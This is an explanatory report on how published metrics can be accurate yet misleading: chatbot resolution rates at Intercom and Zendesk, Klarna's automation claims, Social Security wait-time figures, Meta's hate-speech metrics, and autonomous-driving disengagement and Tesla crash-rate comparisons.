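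The rule also makes some messages more profitable than others. Suppose a customer writes that her order is wrong. If Fin asks which item she means and she leaves, Intercom earns nothing, because Fin's last message was a question. If Fin guesses and she leaves, Intercom earns 99 cents, even though asking may be the better service. A vendor optimising its chatbot for this resolution rate would therefore be rewarded for guessing, but this doesn't show that Intercom designs Fin to guess.

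Intercom has since expanded its charges from resolutions to "outcomes". These include handing a conversation to a human as the planned end of a procedure the operator has set up, also at $0.99, and identifying a promising sales lead, at $9.99. The company says the resolution rate itself stays the same, so an operator that budgets from that rate alone could underestimate its bill.

Zendesk's billing rule is closer to the vendors' argument, since the buyer pays for a customer's silence only if the grader also accepts the conversation. Díaz (2026), in *Zendesk AI Review 2026*, credits Zendesk for this, although her employer sells a competing product and would benefit if buyers distrusted Zendesk. She also reports that she found no published price per resolution, no outside audit of the grader and no documented way to dispute its decisions. These points are specific enough for a buyer to check.

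Zendesk's change also gives buyers less reason to challenge an inflated resolution rate. When the dashboard rate counted only billable conversations, buyers paid for any inflation and so had a reason to complain. The rate now includes contained resolutions, which are free, so it can rise without raising the bill. A support manager who reports the rate to a board has little reason to object to a more flattering number.

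### Disputed charges and repeat contacts

Buyers have complained publicly about both Intercom's and Zendesk's rules. One Intercom customer, who posts as bosbeest, works for a company that makes photo equipment for theme parks, museums and event venues. When the equipment fails, queues form and the venue loses money, so the company's staff want to help at once. If they saw Fin giving a wrong answer and stepped in before the customer had asked for a human, Intercom counted a resolution and charged for it. During a server outage, the staff wrote to affected customers immediately, and the company paid about a dollar for each conversation.

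According to bosbeest, Intercom defended the rule by pointing out that buyers could cheat too. A buyer could avoid ever paying by having employees interrupt after every correct answer, before the customer had time to confirm it. Any payment based on a label that the buyer can influence has this problem. Another customer in the thread suggested letting staff cancel the charge when they take over, and investigating accounts with unusually frequent cancellations.

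Intercom seemed to accept the complaint on 21 May 2025, when it announced at a company event that it would not charge if an employee replied after Fin. It withdrew the statement within about two weeks. A representative wrote in a second thread, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025), that the company had described its billing incorrectly. The help page still says that Intercom charges when an employee joins after Fin's answer and the customer hasn't asked for help.

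The dispute at Zendesk was about waiting time. Under its older rule for automatic replies that suggested help articles, a ticket counted as resolved if the customer had opened an article and nobody had replied publicly for 72 hours. In a comment on *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* (James, 2024), a Zendesk customer describes what happens in busy periods. Someone sends a request at 6:30 on a Thursday morning, reads a suggested article, finds that it doesn't help, and waits for a reply. When an employee answers at about ten on Monday, more than 99 hours later, Zendesk has already labelled the ticket as resolved by the AI.

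Under that rule, a company could raise its chatbot's resolution rate by employing too few people. A Zendesk representative replied that Zendesk had chosen 72 hours because more than 90% of tickets are resolved within that time, and promised to review the rule. The tickets that take longer are probably concentrated in understaffed companies.

Some people in the same discussion doubted even the confirmed cases, because their customers denied pressing the button that closes a request. One person suspected that security software, which opens links in emails to check them, had triggered the button automatically. Another had ruled this out for one affected customer and was still waiting for Zendesk's engineers to find the cause.

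Counting repeat contacts is a partial check on whether the silent customers' problems were solved. Fin's buyer's guide recommends asking what percentage of resolved conversations the same customer reopens within 24 or 48 hours, and says a high resolution rate with a high reopen rate is really a containment rate. In the 1,000-conversation example, if 70 of the 350 silent customers came back with the same problem, the upper end of the range would fall from 70% to 63%, while the lower end would stay at 35%. The check misses anyone who telephones, writes from another address, or switches to another company.

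### Evidence from outside the vendors

There are few published checks of whether customers' problems were really solved, and the most concrete ones come from the buyers in these disputes. In May 2025, bosbeest reviewed all 40 support tickets that had involved Fin over four weeks. Intercom had marked 16 of them (40%) as resolved, but bosbeest judged that Fin had not solved 9 of those 16. That leaves 7 of 40, or 17.5% (the post gives 12.5%, apparently an arithmetic error).

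The Zendesk customer with the Thursday-to-Monday problem tried the article suggestions on about 100 real tickets and found that about 30% were not in fact resolved automatically. Both checks are small, both buyers had a complaint to support, and neither buyer had anyone repeat the classification. The checks also concern older arrangements, especially at Zendesk, which did not then use a language model to check these replies. They show that such errors happen and can be large at a particular company, but they give no error rate for other companies. A post on Intercom's forum, *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved* (2026), makes the same complaint about Fin a year later, but gives no count.

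Larger surveys exist, but they measure self-service resolution in general. Fin's *AI Resolution Rate* cites surveys by the research firm Gartner in which vendors reported 65% self-service resolution, while only 14% of customers felt that their issue was fully resolved. The article doesn't give the sample or the wording of the questions. Because self-service can also include help pages and account menus, the 51-point gap doesn't measure the error in chatbot resolution rates.

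*When Bots Say No, Customers Don’t Let Go* (2025), by the consultancy Bain, reports satisfaction scores from US customers of banks and telecommunications companies. Scores generally averaged between 40 and 50 for simple digital tasks, such as ordering cheques, but sometimes fell near or below zero for complex ones, such as disputing a charge. Bain does not give a sample size, and the scores cover apps and websites as well as chatbots. Still, they suggest that a customer's silence may not mean the same after a difficult question as after an easy one.

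Bain also argues that people are less willing to accept a refusal from a machine than the same refusal from a person. If that is right, some customers who come back have already received a correct answer but dislike it. A reopen rate would then make the chatbot look worse than it is.

Vendors' own benchmarks add little to this evidence. Intercom claims that Fin resolves 76% of conversations on average, across 12,000 customers in one article and more than 8,000 in another. It describes 60–80% as a good rate for a mature chatbot, but says in the same article that differences in definition alone can move reported rates by 20 to 30 percentage points. Because that could account for the whole gap between 60% and 80%, a buyer cannot tell from these figures whether a vendor reporting 80% has a better chatbot than one reporting 60% or only a looser definition of a resolution.

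### Klarna's 700 agents

In early 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna launched a customer-support chatbot that it said could do the work of 700 full-time employees. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* reports that Klarna expected the chatbot to add about $40 million to annual profit.

A figure like "700 employees" measures workload. A company could get it by dividing the number of conversations the chatbot handles by the number one employee can handle. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot that handles 700,000 conversations a month would equal 700 employees who can each handle 1,000. If a quarter of those conversations end without a solution, the figure is still 700, although the chatbot has solved only as many problems as 525 employees would if they solved every one.

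In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that its service quality had suffered. He wanted customers to know that they could always reach a person. Mezha's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, a Ukrainian account of the interview, describes a pilot in which support agents would work remotely and log in when needed. Only two agents had joined by then, and Klarna still expected its total staff to fall from about 3,000 to 2,500 within a year.

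Klarna has changed course on support for difficult cases, but it has not given up on automation. IBTimes UK reports that Klarna's chatbot handled routine enquiries well but struggled where customers needed judgement or empathy, and that the company began recruiting support staff again. Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports that Klarna shrank from around 7,000 employees in 2022 to about 3,000 by early 2026. Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 by 2030, mainly because Klarna will not replace people who leave.

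His admission doesn't refute the claim about 700 employees, since a chatbot can do that much work, some of it badly. But investors who relied on the figure couldn't see the decline in quality. In November 2026, Klarna opened a waiting list for a new AI assistant, separate from the support chatbot, that handles shopping, returns and bookings. Klarna's announcement, *From returns to restaurant bookings*, gives no figure for how many support problems the older chatbot solves.

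## Can a figure pass an audit and still mislead?

An auditor can recalculate a figure from the operator's records and find it correct, even though it does not measure what people take it to measure. In December 2025, the inspector general of the US Social Security Administration (SSA), its internal watchdog, found the agency's published telephone figures accurate. The same audit showed that callers who stayed on the line in January 2025 had waited an average of 100 minutes, while the published average for that month was 30 minutes.

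### The Social Security audit

SSA's national telephone line lets callers use automated services or ask for an employee. In June 2025, SSA removed several figures from its website, including the current wait times for calls and callbacks. According to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA watchdog to audit agency's performance metrics*, Commissioner Frank Bisignano told lawmakers that SSA did not want to discourage people from calling. When Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff then tested the line, many of their calls dropped, and they waited an average of an hour and 45 minutes for an employee, compared with SSA's published average of 13 minutes for June.

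In July, Bisignano and Warren agreed to an audit. Warren asked how SSA calculated its figures and whether it had given the public "accurate and complete" information. Auditors from the SSA Office of the Inspector General tested the formulas, recalculated the monthly figures from the telephone system's data for October 2024 to September 2025, and found that the results matched the figures on the website (*Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics*, 2025).

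The main figure the Social Security Administration (SSA) publishes is the "average speed of answer", the average time callers spend on hold before an employee picks up. If SSA expects the wait to exceed five minutes, it offers to call back. A caller who accepts the first offer is counted in the average as having waited zero minutes, however long the callback takes.

| Average, in minutes | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
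|---|---|---|---|
| Published speed of answer | 13 | 30 | 7 |
| Wait of callers who stayed on the line | 51 | 100 | 19 |
| Wait for a callback | 109 | 152 | 62 |

Over the year, employees answered 9.3 million calls from people who had stayed on the line and made 23.8 million callbacks. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* puts the first group's average wait at 59 minutes. If all the callbacks count as zero, the average for both groups is about 17 minutes, close to the 15 minutes that the auditors give for the year. If the callbacks count at their actual average of 108.6 minutes, the result is

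(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 108.6) / 33.1 ≈ 95 minutes.

Waiting for a callback is less unpleasant than waiting on hold, so SSA has a reason to report the two separately. But someone who wants to know how soon she will speak to an employee needs the 95-minute figure, or better still, both waits.

The zeros also make the trend harder to read. If half of all callers accepted a callback and the rest held for 40 minutes, the published average would be 20 minutes. If four-fifths accepted a callback and the rest still held for 40 minutes, the average would fall to 8 minutes, although nobody would get through any faster. Kathleen Romig, a former SSA employee at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research institute, told Nextgov/FCW that the figure was a poor measure of change because more people were choosing callbacks. She also said that it averaged in people who used only the automated services.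 The auditors' definition does not support this second objection, because it measures the wait from when a caller asks for an employee.

### Callers who got no service

The average waits exclude about 25 million calls that ended without service during the year. Some callers hung up while on hold. Others missed SSA's three attempts to call them back, or never got a callback because SSA cancels any still outstanding at the end of the day. When the queues were full, callers heard a message telling them to try again later.

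Turning callers away can improve the published average speed of answer, because callers who get into the queue have fewer people ahead of them. In March 2025, an average of 29.4% of callers got the busy message, compared with about 6% over the year. The average speed of answer improved that month from 26 minutes to 20. SSA also served more people in March than in any other month, so the busy messages may explain only part of the improvement.

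### What automation did to the totals

SSA's current telephone system, in use since August 2024, includes a chatbot that answers 74 frequently asked questions. Automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in the year before the audit period and almost 2.9 million a month during it. SSA counts these callers as served, which is why it can report 68 million callers served, 65% more than the year before.

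These figures imply that automation accounts for the whole increase. The total of 68 million was 65% higher than the year before, which means there were about 41 million callers in the earlier year. Automation handled roughly 3.6 million of them, and employees handled the other 37 million or so. In the audited year, employees served 33 million, so the number of people who spoke to an employee seems to have fallen by more than a tenth. The comparison is rough because SSA used a different telephone system for most of the earlier year and the auditors did not check that year's data.

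SSA had also been counting some automated calls more than once. If a caller asked how to replace a Social Security card and then where the nearest office was, the software recorded two calls, one for each response. SSA corrected the method in April 2025, and the auditors vouch for the monthly counts from May on. They do not say whether their annual total of 34.7 million automated calls includes a recount of the earlier months.

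A count can be correct without showing whether the automation helped. A caller counts as served by automation if she gets a response and never reaches an employee, much like a contained conversation with a support chatbot. SSA has a survey that could help show whether callers got what they needed, but offers it only to people who have spoken to an employee. Of those who answered, 87% said SSA had resolved their issue on the first contact.

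The 87% figure doesn't cover the 35 million callers served only by automation. Even if employees resolved the issues of 87% of all the callers they served, the share of all served callers whose issues were resolved could be anywhere from 42%, if automation resolved nothing, to 94%, if it resolved everything. SSA collects comments on its website, but these cover all its services together.

### SSA's defence

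The Social Security Administration published its response, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), on the day of the audit. The response quotes the finding of accuracy and attributes the faster service to more people to better technology and staffing decisions. A spokesperson had earlier said that career staff prepared the figures with a long-established method.

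The improvement was real, and it shows in measures that the zeros in the published average do not affect. Between October 2024 and September 2025, the average wait for callers who stayed on the line fell from 51 minutes to 19, and the wait for a callback fell from 109 minutes to 62. The number of calls abandoned in the queue fell from 1.6 million a month to 911,000.

The auditors credit the new telephone system, which can hold up to 40,000 callers in some queues, compared with about 12,000 in total for the old one. They also credit a staff reassignment that had about 1,000 local office employees answering the national line each day from July 2025. The average speed of answer fell from 13 minutes to 7.5 in a month. SSA says it has seen no major problems in the local offices as a result, but the auditors did not examine them.

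However, SSA's press release calls the figure that fell from 30 minutes to 7 "the average wait time". That average includes only callers who held or accepted a callback, and most of them are counted as having waited zero minutes. Warren told Nextgov/FCW that Bisignano had lied about waiting times. The audit contains no finding about his intentions, and an official could make the same mistake just by relying on the figure's name.

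### Meta's proactive rate

Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram and was itself called Facebook until 2021, reports a "proactive rate" for the hate speech it removes or restricts. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) defines it as

proactive rate = posts acted on that Meta found before users reported them / all posts acted on.

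For the last three months of 2021, Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech was 95.9%. This is the share of the hate speech Facebook acted on that it found before users reported it. A hateful post that nobody finds is missing from both the top and the bottom of that fraction, so it cannot lower the rate. A legislator could easily misread the figure as meaning that Facebook catches 96% of all hate speech.

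Suppose that users publish 1,000 hateful posts on Facebook. Facebook finds 48 itself, learns of 2 from users, and removes these 50 after only a handful of views. The other 950 stay up and receive 500,000 of the billion views on the site. The table compares this with a second case, in which another 1,000 hateful posts go undetected and people view them as often as the 950. The numbers are invented.

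| | 1,000 hateful posts | 2,000 hateful posts |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate | 96% | 96% |
| Share of hateful posts removed | 5% | 2.5% |
| Share of all views that show hate speech | 0.05% | 0.10% |

The proactive rate can rise when moderation gets worse. If users had not reported those two posts, Facebook would have removed 48 and found all 48 itself. Its proactive rate would be 100%, but two more hateful posts would still be online.

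The gap in the example resembles one that became public in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed internal documents. Shacknews' *Facebook only moderates 3-5% of hateful content* quotes one document's estimate that Facebook may act on "as little as 3-5% of hate". Gizmodo Australia describes a September 2019 post in which an employee put the share at about 2%. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) contrasts these internal estimates with chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress that the company removed 94% of the hate speech it found. The 94% figure can be true alongside the internal estimates because it covers only the hate speech Facebook found, while they cover all the hate speech on the site.

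### Meta's reply and its prevalence metric

Rosen (2021), then Facebook's vice-president of integrity, replied for the company in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*. He conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", but defended it by pointing out that it had risen from 23.6% to over 97% since the company began reporting it. That rise measures a real change, from relying mostly on users' reports to relying mostly on software. He also argued that counting removals ignores posts that Facebook leaves up but shows to fewer people because it suspects they are hate speech.

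Rosen wanted the public to judge the company by prevalence instead, the estimated share of all content views that show violating content. He put the prevalence of hate speech at 0.05%, or 5 views in every 10,000. Meta estimates prevalence by sampling views and having at least two people check the content against its rules. If they disagree, a third person decides. Unlike the proactive rate, prevalence rises when Facebook misses more posts that people see.

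Meta acknowledges that prevalence assumes harm to be proportional to views. A threat that reaches 200 members of a persecuted minority counts for no more than an insult that 200 other people scroll past. Because prevalence is an average over an enormous number of views, a serious outbreak in one town or language may barely change it. It also depends on how reviewers apply Meta's rules, so it can change when the rules or the reviewers' training changes.

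### What EY examined

In August 2020, Meta promised an independent audit, and it later selected the accounting firm EY as the auditor. Sarang, in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*, presents the audit as applying the principle that "no company should grade its own homework". EY inspected records, recalculated figures and questioned staff. In May 2022, it concluded that Meta had suitably designed its internal controls and that its calculations for the last quarter of 2021 were "fairly stated, in all material respects". Under one of the controls EY assessed, Meta calculates each metric at least twice and investigates differences of more than 0.1% (Meta, 2022).

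EY expressly gave no opinion on Meta's policies or on how Meta identified and labelled violating content, but prevalence is calculated from those labels. If Meta's reviewers had missed half the hate speech in the samples, the published 0.02–0.03% would have been half the true value, and EY's recalculation from the same labels would still have matched it. EY also warned that different acceptable measurement techniques can produce materially different results.

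Later that year, Meta changed how it calculates the proactive rate. According to Meta's *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Fourth Quarter 2022* (2023), the rates shifted in several areas, although the company had not changed how it looked for violations. EY's opinion covered only the figures for the last quarter of 2021, so it did not apply to the new method.

### What Meta reports now

Meta now publishes its figures every six months. For hate speech, which it calls "hateful conduct", it still reports prevalence, the number of posts it acted on, the proactive rate, appeals and restored posts. It also reports precision, the estimated share of its enforcement actions that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts this at about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026.

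Precision measures what share of Meta's removals are correct, not how many violating posts Meta misses. A different denominator can also make wrongful removals look much rarer. By the precision estimate, about 9% of Facebook's enforcement actions are wrong, whereas Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Both figures can be correct because Meta never acts on most posts.

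A policy change has since put the prevalence metric in doubt. In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules on hateful content and began to rely more on user reports for less severe violations. Gay Express' *Meta Under Scrutiny After Hate Content Removals Drop Following Policy Changes* reports that Facebook acted on 1.2 million pieces of hateful conduct from July to September 2025, a drop of 79%. Yet in July 2026 Benjamin Good, a policy director at Meta, told an Australian royal commission that only about 0.02% of content was hateful conduct. Shepparton News reports that he accepted the 79% figure as roughly right but said he did not know what caused the drop.

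The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* argues that Meta must either have been removing huge amounts of hate speech that nobody would have seen, or be failing to measure the hate speech that people do see. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, raised a third possibility about Meta's figures for early 2025. If Meta stops treating a kind of post as a violation, removals fall and the post no longer counts towards prevalence, so prevalence can stay level while users see more of what the old rules prohibited. Fewer mistaken removals would explain only a small part of the drop in removals, since Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in ten of its removals in December 2024 were mistakes.

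An outside count suggests an increase in at least one part of the site. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a study in which hateful comments aimed at US lawmakers rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000 after the change. Comments on politicians are a tiny share of what people see on Facebook, so they could quadruple without visibly affecting prevalence.

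Changes in how reviewers label posts can also produce a trend. Meta reported that nudity on Instagram "appeared to increase" in late 2025 because it had improved its reviewers' training. Meta has also said it will use AI tools to help measure prevalence.

Meta continues to present proactive rates to the public and to legislators. In October 2026, The New Indian Express's *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* reported Meta's claim that it found more than 97% of such content worldwide before users reported it. That percentage is of the 33.2 million items Meta acted on, and the share of all child exploitation content that it found remains unknown.

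### Accuracy and fitness for purpose

An auditor checking a calculation accepts the operator's definition and tests whether the published number follows from the records. Two competent auditors should reach the same answer. EY judged Meta's metrics against criteria Meta had specified, and SSA's auditors recalculated an average after SSA had chosen which values to count as zero.

An auditor checking whether a metric suits its purpose has to start from the decision that someone will make with it. The average speed of answer may help a manager who wants to know how long callers spend on hold, but it misleads a senator who wants to know how long people wait for help. This kind of audit requires judgement about what matters, so experts can disagree. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) describes an earlier expert group that considered whether prevalence,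 the number of posts acted on and the proactive rate were the right metrics, and found them reasonable. They are reasonable as descriptions of how Meta enforces its rules, but the proactive rate is the wrong figure for judging how much hate speech Facebook misses.

SSA's auditors came closer than EY to judging fitness. They published the waits for held calls and callbacks next to the average speed of answer, and pointed out that the zeros lower that average. But their headline finding, which SSA quoted, was that the figures were accurate and service had improved, with no mention of the zeros.

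An overseer often needs no data to test whether a metric suits her purpose. She can imagine that the thing she cares about gets worse and work out what would happen to the figure. SSA's average speed of answer would stay the same if every callback took twice as long, and Facebook's proactive rate would stay the same if the company missed twice as many hateful posts.

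## How well have disengagement counts and crash rates measured automated driving?

From 2014, California required companies testing automated cars on its public roads to report their disengagements, the occasions when a car switched from automated to human driving. A company could improve its disengagement rate without making its cars safer, and careful test drivers could make the rate worse by taking over more often. In April 2026 the state approved rules that drop the metric. Crash rates measure safety more directly, but they depend on which crashes a company counts, how far its cars drove and which human drivers it compares them with.

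### California's disengagement reports

A safety driver in a test car watches the road and takes over when necessary. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), a press release from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), describes a disengagement as the safety driver taking control because of "a technology failure or other concern". The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the new rules, describes the old reporting requirement more broadly, as covering any deactivation of the automated mode, even a routine one. A driver who switched to manual before a lunch break had something to report under the broader description, but probably not under the narrower one.

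The driver decided when to take over, and the company compiled the figures. In the twelve months to 30 November 2025, companies drove more than 9 million test miles in California. Their reports left out testing in simulation, on private roads and in other states, as well as driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs for commercial service.

The DMV says it did not design the reports for comparing companies, and an example with invented numbers shows why. If a company's safety drivers take over once every 1,000 miles downtown and once every 10,000 miles in the suburbs, and the company tests for 50,000 miles in each, it has 55 disengagements. The software is the same in every row of the table.

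| What changes | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,000 | 55 | 1,800 |
| Safety drivers take over twice as readily | 100,000 | 110 | 900 |
| The company does 90% of its testing in the suburbs | 100,000 | 19 | 5,300 |
| The suburban cars move to a deployment permit | 50,000 | 50 | 1,000 |

The company's result halves when its safety drivers are more cautious. Companies therefore had a reason to tell drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would have made testing more dangerous. Campbell's law predicts this kind of harm to the work being measured, although the incentive alone doesn't show that any company acted on it. Moving the suburban cars to a deployment permit also makes the company look worse, even though the state has just judged those cars ready for the public.

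### What replaced them

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the new rules on 28 April 2026. The California DMV says it removed disengagement reporting because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It wanted data on how the vehicles perform rather than on companies' operational decisions or conservative safety practices. Some of those who commented on the draft had also argued that reporting routine deactivations could be a burden. Companies will instead report:

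- takeovers by a test driver in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that keeps the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving
- driverless vehicles that become immobilized
- hard braking during tests
- crashes, in line with federal reporting rules
- miles driven, in both testing and deployment

The DMV is phasing in some of the requirements. Police will also be able to issue a notice to the company when one of its vehicles breaks a traffic law.

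The version that the California DMV proposed in February defines hard braking as slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, and losing at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. A computer can apply this rule without human judgment. But the rule excludes streets with lower speed limits, and it counts braking hard to avoid a child the same as braking hard for a shadow.

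The system-failure metric no longer counts precautionary takeovers, so a cautious driver no longer hurts the company's figures. However, it needs more judgement, because somebody at the company has to decide whether the driver was responding to a failure or only being careful. If the software is running normally but misjudges a cyclist's path, and the driver grabs the wheel, the company could argue that nothing had failed, since the definition covers malfunctions and degradation. The new metric may therefore miss some of the takeovers that an overseer would most like to know about.

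The mileage requirement is probably the most useful change. It covers commercial service as well as testing, so the DMV will be able to turn crash counts into rates.

### How Tesla calculates its figures

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches the road. It counts as driver assistance, Level 2 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International. California's disengagement reports covered only Level 3 and above, so they never included FSD. In July 2025, according to Reuters (2026), Tesla's chief financial officer described a car on FSD as ten times safer. Tesla revised its method that November and now claims FSD is seven times safer than the average human driver.

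Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet* reports that a "major collision" in these figures is one that sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. The car's sensors detect the crash, and the car sends the data to Tesla. A crash counts against FSD if the feature was active at any time in the five seconds before it, whoever was at fault. In *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025), Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, approves of ignoring fault and quotes Tesla's reason for the five seconds, which is to allow for the time drivers need to recognize a hazard and take control.

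Tesla calculates the national average distance per crash by dividing all the miles driven in the United States by the estimated number of vehicles in police-reported crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Federal sources do not separate highways from other roads in a way that matches Tesla's data, so Tesla uses the split from its own manually driven cars. It estimates the national rate of minor collisions by multiplying the national rate of major collisions by the ratio of minor to major collisions among manually driven Teslas. The "U.S. average" for minor collisions is therefore not based on a national count of them, and any error in the major rate carries over into it.

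Tesla acknowledges that differences in reporting criteria, sample size and unreported crashes may skew the national average up or down. It cites a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage are not reported to police. Tesla detects crashes with its own sensors, so this underreporting makes the average driver look safer by comparison. Tesla still calls the safety benefit "clear and undeniable", basing the claim mainly on a comparison of Teslas using FSD with Teslas driven manually.

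Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, presents that comparison in more detail and with more caution. It compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have automatic emergency braking and similar features. FSD had 69% fewer major collisions per mile on arterial roads, 50% fewer on urban collector roads (the main streets within a town) and 40% fewer on local ones. Tesla warns that it could not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the driving, and that the results are not causal estimates.

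### Five seconds or thirty

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, requires carmakers to report certain crashes if the driving system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. This attribution window is longer than Tesla's, which is five seconds. NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that 30 seconds allows for the handover between automated and manual control and for drivers' confusion about which mode the car is in. Koopman and Reuters both object that Tesla's window leaves out crashes that Full Self-Driving (FSD) may have helped to cause.

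In an invented example, a fleet drives 100 million miles with its assistance system on and another 100 million with it off, and has 180 crashes in all. The system is on at impact in 40 of them. It switches off less than five seconds before impact in 10, and between five and thirty seconds before impact in 30. The other 100 happen during ordinary manual driving. Any crash that does not count against the system counts against the human drivers.

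| Attribution window | Crashes counted against the system | Miles per crash with the system | Crashes counted against human drivers | Human crashes per system crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On at impact only | 40 | 2.5 million | 140 | 3.5 |
| 5 seconds | 50 | 2 million | 130 | 2.6 |
| 30 seconds | 80 | 1.25 million | 100 | 1.25 |

With a 30-second window, the system looks slightly safer than human drivers. With a 5-second window, it looks more than twice as safe, although the 180 crashes are the same. The comparison changes more than the system's own crash rate because the 30 disputed crashes move from the system's count to the human drivers' count. A short window also favours software that gives up control early in difficult situations.

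A long window can also produce errors, by including crashes that FSD did not cause. For example, a driver might switch FSD off at the entrance to a car park and hit a pillar 20 seconds later entirely through her own fault. Publishing the crash rate under both windows would show how much the choice of window changes FSD's rate. Neither Koopman nor Reuters quantifies the effect, and Reuters notes that Tesla keeps its underlying crash data secret.

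### Airbags, tow trucks and old cars

The largest error Reuters found is that the two figures use different definitions of a crash. Tesla counts its own crashes only if an airbag or similar restraint deployed, but the national figure includes crashes in which a car was towed and no airbag deployed. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, recalculated the older claim for Reuters, counting only airbag crashes for both groups. He found that Teslas using FSD or Autopilot, a simpler system meant for highways, travelled about three times as far between crashes as the average vehicle, rather than ten times. Two other researchers checked his work.

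Tesla says it chose the federal data set on towed vehicles because, of the three it considered, that one came closest to the severity of its own major collisions. It may have been the best of the three, but it also records airbag deployments, so Tesla could have made a direct comparison. The newer claim of seven times has the same mismatch. If the correction were about the same size, seven would become a little over two.

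Teslas are also newer, averaging 4.1 years old against 12.8 for all US vehicles. Many older cars lack automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings, which other manufacturers now offer too. Benedetti did not adjust for this, and he told Reuters that his result does not mean FSD is three times safer.

Comparing Teslas with other Teslas removes much of the age problem. On highways, according to figures Koopman takes from Tesla's report, cars using FSD went 8.9 million miles per major collision, compared with 5 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features and 1.5 million for the average US vehicle. FSD looks 5.9 times as safe as the national average but only 1.8 times as safe as manually driven Teslas. Those manually driven Teslas went 3.3 times as far per major collision as the average vehicle without using FSD, so that difference comes from the cars, their drivers,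 where they drive and the mismatched crash definitions.

### Where and when drivers use FSD

According to Tesla, highways accounted for 63% of FSD miles in North America in 2025 and 46% of miles in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Major collisions are less frequent on highways, with one per 1.5 million miles nationally compared with one per 505,000 miles elsewhere, by Tesla's figures. At those rates, raising the highway share from 46% to 63% would cut crashes by about a sixth even if no one drove differently. That is too little to explain a sevenfold difference, and comparing each type of road separately removes most of the effect of the road mix.

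Drivers' choice of when to use FSD on a given road is harder to correct for. If a driver uses it in clear weather but takes over in fog, FSD will look safer than her own driving, even on the same street. Koopman mentions reports that FSD switches itself off in sun glare, which leaves the human to drive the more dangerous stretch. He also objects that Tesla does not clearly define what it counts as a highway. To show how much this could matter, he compares Tesla's highway and non-highway collision rates with federal death rates on rural and urban roads. The two sets of rates cover different road categories and different outcomes, so the mismatch he finds does not show that Tesla's split is wrong.

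Every FSD crash rate also reflects the supervising driver's interventions. When the driver brakes in time for a pedestrian the software missed, no crash occurs, and the miles still lower FSD's crash rate. Tesla itself attributes its collision results partly to the driver's ability to take over. The figures may help someone decide whether to use FSD while paying attention, but they cannot show how often the software would crash on its own.

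A count of driver interventions would be more informative about that, and Tesla keeps one. Former employees told Reuters that screens in a Utah office where workers label driving footage displayed the miles between interventions. One of them said the number went "up and down like the stock market" without consistent improvement. That account is one person's recollection, and cautious drivers and easy routes would distort this metric as they do California's.

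### Crashes that leave no record

A violent enough crash can destroy the equipment that would report it. Koopman says he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data because of the damage. Such gaps could make a death rate based on Tesla's data badly wrong. They probably have little effect on the rate of major collisions, because most crashes that set off an airbag kill nobody, and because manually driven Teslas can lose their data in the same way.

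Tesla doesn't publish a fatality rate, arguing that automatic crash reports do not show whether anyone died. Koopman replies that the company could check the lawsuits against it and claims to its own insurance business. Tesla does claim that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year. Some researchers consulted by Reuters called the number meaningless because it assumes that FSD-equipped Teslas replace every US vehicle, including motorcycles and freight trucks.

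Koopman concludes that Tesla's report shows "nothing useful" about FSD's practical safety. That is a fair judgment of the comparison with the national average, but Tesla's breakdown by road type answers part of his criticism. The remaining dispute is over how much of the difference in crash rates comes from drivers choosing to use FSD when driving is easier.

### Why federal crash reports do not give rates

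Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required named companies to report certain crashes. They must report a crash involving driver assistance such as FSD if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Companies whose vehicles drive themselves must also report crashes that lead to a tow, and some with only property damage. The order applies even if a company learns of a crash from a lawsuit or a newspaper rather than from the car's own data, so the reports can include crashes that Tesla's automatic system misses.

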